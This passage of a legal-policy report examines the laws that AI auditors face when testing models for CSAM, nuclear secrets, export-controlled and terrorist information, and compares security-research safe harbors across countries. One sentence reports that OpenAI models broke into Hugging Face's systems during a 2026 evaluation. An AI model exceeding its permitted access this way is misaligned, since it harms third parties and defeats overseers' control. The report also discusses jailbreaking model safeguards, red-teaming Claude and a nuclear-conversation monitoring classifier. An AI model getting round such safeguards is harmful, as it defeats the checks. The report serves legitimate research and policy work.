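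Most government secrets become classified only when an official decides to classify them. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Atomic Energy Act instead treats Restricted Data as classified from the moment it exists, whoever created it. On this view, a chatbot could produce classified information on an auditor's laptop even if the model was trained only on public sources.

The department's rules are less absolute. They presume that new information fitting the definition is classified until the department's Director of Classification decides, but the Director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. If a private person generated the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and must do so in writing. The rules also presume that basic science and general descriptions of how nuclear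 material is produced are unclassified. An auditor who obtains a detailed answer about weapon design therefore cannot assume that she is free to share it, even though no official has classified it.

An auditor who asks a model for Restricted Data is fairly safe, because under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and the section that follows it, acquiring such data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. Disclosing it with that intent can lead to life imprisonment. A person who discloses it without that intent can still face up to ten years in prison if they have "reason to believe" that someone will use it for either purpose. An auditor who published a detailed answer to show how dangerous a model was could meet that standard, but one who reported it privately to an American developer so that the company could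 fix the problem probably would not.

A 1979 case shows how little the government may need to prove. Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to write an article for *The Progressive* magazine about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. According to Zhang and Henderson, the judge seemed to take "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the information could do harm. An audit report that stressed the danger of a model's answer might supply the same evidence against its author. The decision is a weak precedent, though, because it was a trial judge's preliminary order and the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

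Auditors will also find it hard to check whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct. The Energy Department forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of such information when they see it in public. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* makes it a crime for current and former government employees and contractors to knowingly disclose Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, even if they mean no harm. It also covers anyone who conspires to receive the data. If an auditor arranged for a retired weapons scientist to mark a model's answers, both could face prosecution. The department grants private access permits, but these cover civil uses of atomic energy, according to regulations reproduced by FindLaw.

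Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an open model might be "born secret" if they contained nuclear information that anyone could retrieve. The developer of a closed model can filter its outputs, so only the outputs might qualify. No court has decided either point.

### Showing an answer to a foreign colleague

US export controls can apply to a conversation inside an American office, because giving controlled information to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Two sets of regulations apply this rule. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology.

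*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how export controls affect tests of biological risk, which often rely on foreign experts. Suppose an American auditor in Boston obtains a controlled answer about a pathogen and wants a second opinion from three colleagues who are Canadian, British and Brazilian citizens without US permanent residence. If the EAR apply, she may be able to show it to the Canadian and the Briton without a licence, because their countries belong to the Australia Group, whose members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. She would probably need a licence for the Brazilian. If the answer falls under the ITAR, she would need government authorisation for all three.

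Authorisation can take a month or more, but developers often want to finish an evaluation within weeks. Both departments can issue multi-year authorisations for named people, which would suit a permanent audit team better than a short academic project.

Good intentions do not protect an auditor from civil penalties under these rules, although a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, but the exclusion may not cover a model's answer. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and that a reply to one user is not a publication. Posting the answer on an open website would probably make it "published" under the EAR. The ITAR recognise fewer ways of making information public, so the same post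 might be an illegal export under them.

The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested whether this problem is real. With help from a former government adviser on the ITAR, it put straightforward questions to models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control, in at least one category of military equipment. The researchers did not build anything to check that the answers were accurate. The institute published the overall result but withheld the categories, which shows that an auditor can report a dangerous capability without releasing the answers that demonstrate it.

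If a foreign auditor obtains export-controlled information from a closed American model, the developer is probably the exporter, because it decides who gets access. Just Security notes that being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the developer. Developers therefore have a legal reason to turn away even well-qualified foreign auditors.

Another rule bars Americans anywhere in the world from activities that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, knowing includes being aware of a "high probability" of a forbidden use, and people who deliberately avoid the facts still count as knowing. An auditor might worry that getting a model to produce information about weapons counts as assistance. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, since testing a model is very different from developing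 a weapon, but they want the Commerce Department to say so.

They also propose exemptions that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists from low-risk countries, if they screened their staff, kept records and accepted government audits. OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that export controls also give companies a reason to test their models, because a company could be liable for its model's answers.

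In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a foreign auditor ask the models even a harmless question. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

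### Teaching someone to make a weapon

Section 842(p) of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to teach the making or use of explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making or using them. It applies only if the person intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular recipient plans to.

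Congress took several years to pass this law, partly because of concerns about free speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*. A Department of Justice report had advised that the government generally may not punish people for spreading truthful, lawfully obtained information, even if it would be dangerous if used. The intent requirement makes the offence compatible with the First Amendment. In *U.S. v. Coronado*, a man charged over a 2003 demonstration of how to make a destructive device argued that the law was too broad and vague, but the court refused to dismiss the charge.

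An auditor who asks a model for such information is not teaching anyone. Publishing the answer would not break Section 842(p) either, unless she wanted someone to use it for violence or knew that a recipient planned to. She could be at risk, for example, if she sent the full answers to a stranger who had told her about a planned attack. Almost all good-faith testing therefore falls outside Section 842(p), but publishing the answer could still breach export controls or the Atomic Energy Act.

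### The UK's research defence for terrorist material

An auditor can commit an offence much earlier under British law. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online, and the maximum sentence is now 15 years. The prosecution does not have to show a terrorist purpose. An auditor who asks a chatbot for help with an attack and gets a useful answer may commit the offence by reading it, and again by saving it as a test result.

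Section 58 has always had a defence of "reasonable excuse". An amendment in 2019 gave examples, and the *Terrorism Act 2000* now lists these cases among those in which a person has one:

- the person did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained such information
- the person acted for the purposes of work as a journalist
- the person acted for the purposes of academic research.

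For an auditor, this defence is much better than the "legitimate reason" defence for possessing CSAM, because it expressly mentions research and applies to making a record as well as keeping one. It also places a lighter burden on the accused, who must prove the defence in CSAM cases. Under section 118 of the Act, the accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

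Some auditors still cannot be sure that the defence covers them. The Act does not define academic research, so a university team is in a stronger position than a commercial firm that tests models for a fee. The firm could argue that its work is a reasonable excuse, since the Act's list of excuses is not exhaustive, but a jury might have to decide. The defence also applies only to section 58. An auditor who published a model's answers in full would have to consider the separate offence of disseminating terrorist publications, which requires intent or recklessness.

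Section 58 shows that Parliament is willing to protect people based on their purpose, without approving them beforehand, even when the information could help someone kill. This does not settle whether Parliament should do the same for CSAM, because the law treats each copy of an abuse image as a further wrong to the child, whereas a terrorist manual in a researcher's files harms nobody unless someone uses it.

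### How the rules compare

| Material | What the law mainly forbids | Role of intent | Lawful access | Who can verify a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | Making, possessing, viewing or sharing it | A good purpose is rarely a defence | Hotlines and police | Hotlines and police, who can tell an auditor whether an image is illegal |
| US Restricted Data | Disclosing it, or acquiring it with hostile intent | Decisive for acquiring, but "reason to believe" is enough for disclosing | Security clearance, or a permit for civil uses | Cleared experts, who may not confirm it to outsiders |
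| US export-controlled information | Releasing it to a foreign person without authorisation | Irrelevant to civil penalties | Open to Americans if unclassified; foreigners may need a licence | Qualified Americans, and foreigners with any authorisation they need |
| US weapons instructions | Teaching or distributing them for violence | Essential to the offence | No permission needed under section 842(p) | Any expert, unless another law applies |
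| UK terrorist information | Collecting, recording, viewing or possessing it | No terrorist purpose needed, but research can be an excuse | Anyone with a reasonable excuse | Other researchers with their own excuse |

A hotline can confirm a suspected abuse image for an auditor. With nuclear weapons, an auditor may be allowed to obtain a model's answer but have no way to check whether it is correct, so the most sensitive tests depend on governments.

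### Tests inside government

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test models in classified environments. Government experts there can compare a model's answers with what they know to be true.

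The Decoder reported that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on then-unreleased models. Developers give it versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what information a model contains as well as what it refuses to reveal. Bloomfield and colleagues note that developers also work with the UK's AI Security Institute and with private evaluators.

Other outsiders rarely get this access. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed company policies and found that they did not allow researchers to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess national security threats. One exception was a programme in which Anthropic paid researchers who found general ways around its safeguards in high-risk areas, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

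Outsiders also learn less about the results of classified tests. The findings may be classified, and an encouraging summary is hard to evaluate if outsiders can't see the questions or how the experts marked the answers.

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, shows how much a developer can disclose. NNSA staff began red teaming Claude in April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In August 2025, Anthropic described how the two had then built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons:

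1. After a year of red teaming, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons questions from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, so that it did not have to show NNSA its users' conversations.
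4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic refined it.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Since 96.2% of its labels were correct overall, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still get all 80 right about one time in 11, so the test could not rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent.

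The classifier raised some false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The *Progressive* case suggests a reply, because the government complained there that someone had worked out a secret from public information. The red teaming would have to test whether Claude could do the same, but Anthropic's announcement gives results only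 for the classifier.

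## What does legal protection for security researchers teach?

People who look for flaws in software have slowly gained legal protection, first through promises from companies and prosecutors, and more recently through laws in a few countries. Their experience gives AI auditors a workable definition of good faith and some tested conditions for protection. But the same rules can't simply be extended to CSAM, because hacking is legal when the computer's owner agrees to it, while nobody can give permission to possess CSAM.

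### From legal threats to rewards

In the 1990s, researchers who found a software flaw often published the full details, because many companies ignored private reports until their customers heard about the problem. Some companies and industry groups responded with legal threats. In 2001, Edward Felten's team at Princeton University withdrew a paper on defeating music watermarks after the Recording Industry Association of America warned that presenting it could break copyright law. The team presented the paper a few months later.

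Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise in which a researcher privately reports a flaw to the software's maker, allows time for a repair (often 90 days), and then publishes. In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier (2025) argues that this compromise became possible only because full publication had been the norm, and that it works only while researchers can still threaten to publish. A company can remove that threat by requiring researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement before it accepts a report.

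Companies later began to pay for reports through programmes called bug bounties. In November 2016 the US Defense Department opened a permanent channel for reporting flaws in its websites and promised not to take legal action against people who followed its rules. In July 2026, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies jointly published guidance on running a disclosure programme, including wording for such promises, known as safe harbor, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the law of security research.

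### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for example, the person acted for financial gain. Victims can also sue if their losses are large enough. The Act has no exception for research.

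For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of use was a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, and he had only misused a part that was open to him. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits without any technical barrier. The ruling therefore reduces but does not remove the legal risk for an auditor who ignores a chatbot's terms of use.

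In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes this as a long-standing informal position that the department had now made official. To count as good faith, research must meet all of these requirements:

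- the person accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw
- they work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public
- they use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

Under the policy, calling something research also does not excuse bad faith, such as finding flaws to extort money from the owners.

This definition is more useful than a test of motive alone because prosecutors can compare a person's stated purpose with what they did. Someone who sincerely wants to protect patients but tests a hospital's live network without precautions would fail the second requirement. Someone who works carefully but then sells the flaw to criminals would fail the third.

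The definition fits AI audits less well because it refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability". An image generator that will turn a photograph of a real person into a nude image is dangerous, but its code may be running correctly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that, for this reason, existing protections may not cover tests for synthetic intimate imagery, discrimination or toxic language.

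### What the policy does not bind

The 2022 policy applies only to federal prosecutors, and every state has its own computer crime law. In 2021 the governor of Missouri called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had discovered that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers. The newspaper had delayed its story until the state fixed the problem. A county prosecutor took about four months to decide not to bring charges.

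The policy doesn't affect civil liability under the CFAA either, according to an analysis on JD Supra. Researchers can also face lawsuits under other laws. *Policy Pulse* reported that in July 2026 a federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on breaking into iPhones, on the ground that it contained trade secrets.

A later administration could withdraw the policy without asking Congress. The department has moved its 2022 announcement to a web archive, with a warning that the information may be outdated. The policy is still in the manual for federal prosecutors, but the protection depends on the department's continued support. Other promises from the executive have the same weakness. In August 2026 President Trump authorised vetted private firms to carry out offensive cyber operations, but *Policy Pulse* noted that his memorandum left the CFAA unchanged.

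### Section 1201 and the 2024 decision on AI research

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998, forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Copyright protects software, so a researcher who breaks a device's encryption to examine its program can violate the section even if she never distributes a copy.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the US Copyright Office. An exemption for good-faith security research dates from 2015, and its definition of good faith is very similar to the Justice Department's.

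In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption for AI research. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that they wanted it to cover research on "trustworthiness", not only security or safety, which would have included studies of bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote in favour of specific protection for AI research, but the Copyright Office rejected the request, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

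The reasons for the refusal were partly good news for researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office thought an exemption unnecessary in part because section 1201 does not apply to several common methods:

- writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after the company has banned or suspended an old one
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

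A company that threatened to sue under section 1201 over these methods alone would have a weak case. It could still sue for breach of contract or try to use the CFAA, because the decision interprets only section 1201. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the Center's analysis, represented the Hacking Policy Council before the Copyright Office, but the analysis openly describes what the researchers failed to get.

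The refusal matters most where a model is behind a real technical lock. Suppose a phone app contains an encrypted image model. An auditor who breaks the encryption to find out whether attackers could steal users' photographs can probably rely on the security research exemption. If she breaks the same encryption in the same way to find out whether the model produces degrading pictures of women, she may have no exemption.

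A new round began in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) states that the Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will need further evidence. The security research exemption, which Blaze and Bellovin asked the Office to renew, should therefore last until October 2030. The Office has sorted requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, with comments due between December 2026 and March 2027. If none of those classes leads to protection for AI trustworthiness research, supporters will have to wait for the next round.

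The process also takes a lot of time. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, describes dozens of organisations spending thousands of hours on the previous round to get permission for activities that copyright law otherwise allowed. An exemption that expires lets the government correct mistakes, but a small university team may not have the resources to keep applying for renewal.

### Promises from AI companies

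*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) asked AI companies to make two promises to people who test their released systems. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend the researchers' accounts.

The promise about accounts may matter more in daily practice. The most widely used models run on the companies' own computers, so a researcher who loses her account can no longer study them. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had already suspended some researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. They also describe researchers choosing less sensitive subjects to avoid trouble, such as testing text instead of more provocative images. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their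 colleagues, so it does not show how common the problem is.

A technical safe harbor could also attract people who only pretend to do research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who receives a protected account. A company could instead keep its normal enforcement but explain its suspensions and offer a proper appeal. Protected accounts would prevent more interruptions, while appeals would be open to people without connections to a recognised institution.

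In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued to US policymakers that Congress already encourages companies to protect security researchers but does not do the same for AI safety research.

AI companies have given outside researchers only partial protection. OpenAI, for example, pays outsiders who report security flaws in its systems and says it values good-faith hackers. But in 2025 the rules for the leading chatbots still gave outsiders little room to bypass safeguards when studying national security risks.

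In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published standard terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An organisation that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. CyberScoop reported that the terms build on the Justice Department's policy but also cover research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. If enough AI developers adopt them, the terms could therefore protect much of the research that the word "security" leaves out.

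Disputes about good faith will remain. HackerOne's general terms for security research exclude extortion and advise researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. AI research has fewer settled customs. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers differed widely on whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts they had used.

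A company's permission also covers only its own systems. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An auditor whose test had the same result could not use OpenAI's consent as a defense.

### Belgium, Portugal and the UK

Since February 2023, Belgian law has let people look for security flaws in a system without the owner's permission if they meet certain conditions. Portugal adopted a similar rule in December 2025. The table compares both countries' conditions with the US charging policy.

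| Condition | Belgium | Portugal | US Justice Department policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | First notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours, full report within 72 hours | Immediate report to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre | No set deadline |
| Proportionality | Nothing beyond what is needed to confirm the flaw | Nothing beyond what is needed to find the flaw, no disruption, and no use of certain techniques such as phishing | Designed to avoid harm |
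| Data | No set deadline for deletion, but unnecessary copying is disproportionate | Kept confidential and deleted within ten days of the repair | No specific rule |
| Money | No intent to defraud or cause harm | No gain beyond normal professional pay | Extortion counts as bad faith |

Researchers have more certainty under the two European laws because they can check most of the conditions before starting and keep records showing they met them. But the laws also demand more of them. A volunteer may struggle to send a first notice within a day, and Belgian researchers need the national centre's agreement before they publish. That requirement weakens the pressure on companies that Schneier thinks makes coordinated disclosure work.

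A Dutch case shows how strictly a court can apply proportionality. In 2013 a court fined the politician Henk Krol €750 for entering a medical laboratory's system with someone else's password. The court accepted that he wanted to expose poor security, but held that he went too far by looking up and printing more patient records than he needed.

The Belgian and Portuguese laws also cover only particular offences, such as unauthorised access and interception of data. If a researcher found abuse images on a badly secured server in Brussels and copied them as proof, the law might protect her for accessing the server but would not protect her for keeping the copies.

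The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* came into force without a defence for security research. A person who knowingly gains unauthorised access can face up to two years in prison, even if they damage nothing and report what they find. CyberUp, an industry campaign, has proposed a defence that would depend on the balance of harm and benefit, proportionality, intent and the researcher's competence. Competence is a useful criterion because a well-meaning amateur can do a lot of damage.

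In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and report flaws, subject to safeguards. The police have other priorities, and Poireault (2026) reports in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* that two police chiefs used a prosecution over the hacking of Transport for London to argue for new powers.

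Other countries are still debating reform. Latvia's defence ministry consulted the public on a safe harbor for researchers until late August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. In Germany, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German Informatics Society, recommends changes to computer crime law. It also discusses trade secrets and copyright, since a researcher who is safe from prosecution for hacking could still face a claim over either.

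### Has protection increased disclosure?

Fear of legal trouble discourages some researchers from reporting flaws. In a survey of 414 security researchers, published in 2016 by a group the US Commerce Department convened, 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from reporting a flaw to a company. But 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, so most were already cooperating with companies without much legal protection.

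The Defense Department had received 50,000 reports through its channel by March 2024, an average of nearly 7,000 a year. People will use a lawful route if one exists. It is unclear how many of the reports resulted from the legal promise, because the department also gave researchers an address to write to and public credit for their work. A large number of reports also does not necessarily mean better security. *Policy Pulse* reported that by July 2026 the volume of reports produced with AI had begun to overwhelm the maintainers of some software. Hotlines could face a similar burden if many new auditors began sending them suspected CSAM.

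In the best-known abuse of a bug bounty, two men stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016 and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Both men later pleaded guilty to an extortion conspiracy, and a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

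The research label did not protect anyone in that case, which suggests that courts can recognise extortion when they see the evidence, but the label did delay discovery by a year. An AI developer could hide an embarrassing audit in the same way, by paying the auditor to stay silent, so good-faith rules need to cover companies too.

A polite request for a reward can be harder to judge. In 2022, police in Malta arrested students who had reported a flaw in an app called FreeHour and asked about payment. The government later backed a pardon for them. Portugal's rule against any gain beyond normal pay would make such cases clearer, but it might discourage independent researchers who live on rewards.

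### Where the comparison with CSAM breaks down

The most important difference is that an owner's permission can make hacking lawful, but not the possession of prohibited material. An auditor commits no hacking offence if a cloud company asks her to break into its storage, but if she finds CSAM there and copies it, the company's permission is not a defence to a charge of possession.

Rewriting HackerOne's terms therefore cannot turn them into a safe harbor for CSAM testing. A prosecutor's promise could offer more protection, and US reformers have proposed an assurance letter for this purpose. But a promise modelled on the 2022 policy would have the same gaps as that policy, so a child whose photograph an auditor had used could still bring the kind of lawsuit that Dean Boland lost.

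Security researchers can also usually stop before they do much harm. They can show that a database is open by retrieving one record, or sometimes none. Similarly, an auditor of training data can send links to a hash-matching service without opening the files. But someone who directly tests whether an image generator can produce illegal images cannot stop early in this way, because the first successful result is itself an illegal image. The closest alternatives are proxy tests and tests that generate no images.

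CSAM also stays harmful for longer than a description of a security flaw. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the update, the description is of little use to an attacker. A photograph of a child's abuse remains harmful even after a developer has removed it from a dataset. Portugal's ten-day limit for deleting data is reasonable for customer records, but it would let an auditor keep CSAM for up to ten days after the repair.

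This difference is smaller for some tests than for others. If an auditor generates an image of a wholly invented child on an isolated computer and destroys it at once, no victim's photograph has spread further. She has still been exposed to the image, and it could resemble a real child, but the case for an exemption is stronger than it is for keeping real photographs. Some software flaws are also almost as hard to undo as a leaked image. A developer cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, although it can repair a closed service overnight.

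Coordinated disclosure depends on the recipient wanting to fix the problem. The developer of a commercial image service usually wants to, but a person who built a LoRA adapter to produce CSAM does not, and a private warning would only give them time to move it elsewhere. The auditor would have to report the adapter to the hosting site, a hotline or the police instead.

Security researchers often attach a demonstration of the flaw to their report, but an auditor who attached an abuse image would be distributing CSAM, even if the developer were willing to receive it. She can instead send a web address, a hash or the share of requests that the system refused. She can also still pressure a company by publishing her findings without the images, as Stanford did with LAION-5B.

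Security researchers won protection after two decades in which many of them took legal risks and proved useful. Auditors cannot and should not build the same record by producing CSAM, so a legislature would have to judge their reliability mainly from lawful work with stand-in material, hashes and the internals of adapters.

An AI auditor would also have to give notice before the test, stating who will do it, where and for how long. Belgium can let a security researcher report a flaw up to a day after finding it, because her brief access to a computer has usually done little damage. But an auditor who generated or downloaded CSAM before giving notice would already have committed an offence. And if the law accepted later notice, any offender caught with such images could claim that he was about to report them.

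## What can auditors do through hotlines and police, and at what cost?

Auditors who are not allowed to hold CSAM can work with a hotline or police force that is. The auditor sends links or software, and the hotline or police force keeps the images and sends back results. Researchers already use such partnerships to check datasets and to test software that detects abuse images. The partnerships are less useful for finding out what an image generator can produce, because only the police are allowed to generate CSAM, and they can lack the money or expertise.

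### NCMEC and its contractors

NCMEC is a private nonprofit, but Congress gives it duties and an annual grant by law. The duties listed in the U.S. Code (2020) include running the CyberTipline and working with technology companies, nonprofits and others to reduce the circulation of abuse images online.

The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for NCMEC* protects NCMEC and its staff from lawsuits and prosecution over this work unless they commit intentional misconduct or act recklessly, with malice or for an unrelated purpose. NCMEC must let as few employees as possible see the images that companies report, and must destroy those images when a law enforcement agency tells it to.

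An auditor can report suspected CSAM to NCMEC but has no right to its hash list. The U.S. Code's *Use to combat child pornography of technical elements* lets NCMEC share hashes from its reports with providers, solely to help them stop online child sexual exploitation. Most auditors are not providers. NCMEC can still choose to help researchers, as it did when it supplied hashes for the Stanford audit of LAION-5B.

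Contractors have had stronger protection since 2024. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, bars most lawsuits and criminal charges against a vendor that NCMEC has hired and designated to support its work on online abuse images. A vendor that stores or transfers the images must:

- secure them to a federal cybersecurity standard and encrypt them
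- let as few employees as possible have access
- pay for an independent security audit every year and promptly fix any problems it finds.

A university laboratory could in principle become a vendor and check a dataset on NCMEC's behalf. But unlike NCMEC, a vendor loses its protection if it is negligent, so a carelessly configured server could expose the laboratory to a charge of possession. The work would also have to serve NCMEC's functions, and a study designed for the laboratory's own purposes might not. NCMEC presumably could not hire anyone to generate CSAM, since it has no authority to do so itself.

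### The IWF and the UK police database

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) relies on an agreement about how prosecutors and police will use their discretion, though it is not a party to it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the National Police Chiefs' Council, signed in November 2022, recognises the IWF as the body that receives reports of abuse images and gets them removed. It explains how the authorities will apply the defence that the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* created for people who need to copy an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

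The IWF may keep images for up to two years to carry out its role. The memorandum gives three examples of permitted uses: training company staff who have to deal with CSAM, producing hashes, and training the IWF's own classifiers. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include testing a generator or giving outside researchers access.

Some of the images come from the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which the Home Office launched in 2014. Every UK police force can use it to share images and recognise known ones on seized devices, according to the government's guide, *Child abuse image database (CAID)*. The IWF describes itself as the only body outside law enforcement with access. An auditor therefore cannot search CAID directly, but may be able to get hashes from the IWF, as LAION did.

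The memorandum also offers something close to advance permission. Officers acting for a chief constable or the National Crime Agency can give an organisation written authority to handle abuse images. If its staff keep to the conditions, the police will not open a criminal investigation. The authority must serve one of a few purposes, such as preventing or detecting offences under the Protection of Children Act.

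An auditor who needs to check a dataset could reasonably ask for such an authority. An auditor who wants to test a generator would have a weaker case, because the memorandum assumes that a person copies an image in order to report it, and an auditor who generates one has no offender to report. The authority is only a promise about discretion, but an organisation that holds it is in a much better position than an organisation with only good intentions.

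### Sending links or code to the images

In the simplest arrangement, which Stanford used with the Canadian hotline, the hotline's analysts open the suspected images and say which are illegal. The auditor never has to see an image, but she cannot tell which decisions were close. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which police specialists often disagreed about whether a picture was indecent and how old the person was, especially with older teenagers. An auditor should therefore ask the hotline to count doubtful cases separately.

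Auditors can also send software to the place where the images are. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse*, did this with Dyżurnet, a Polish hotline that belongs to the same research institute as they do:

1. Hotline staff labelled 19,266 images, most of them from public reports. For 7,688 of these, they also marked each person and any visible private body parts.
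2. The researchers wrote classifiers to recognise sexually explicit images and ran them remotely on an isolated server.
3. They received overall results, such as the share of images that each classifier had judged correctly. They could look at lawful images in the collection but not at illegal ones.
4. They changed the classifiers and ran them again.

The best classifier was right about 90.17% of the images. It did not estimate age, so it would need a second program to tell CSAM from adult pornography. An earlier version was right about 89.57%, or about 46 fewer of the 7,688 images. The researchers assumed that some of the hotline's labels were wrong but could not open the images to check, so it is hard to know whether such a small gain was real. They could study the classifier's mistakes only on lawful pictures, where it tended to misjudge people with food near their mouths and scenes with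 a bed.

An auditor could use the same method to test whether a developer's CSAM filter works. The developer would send the filter to the hotline, the hotline would run it on illegal and lawful images, and the auditor would receive the rates of missed images and false alarms. The hotline would not have to generate or release any images.

### Building with stand-ins and testing with the police

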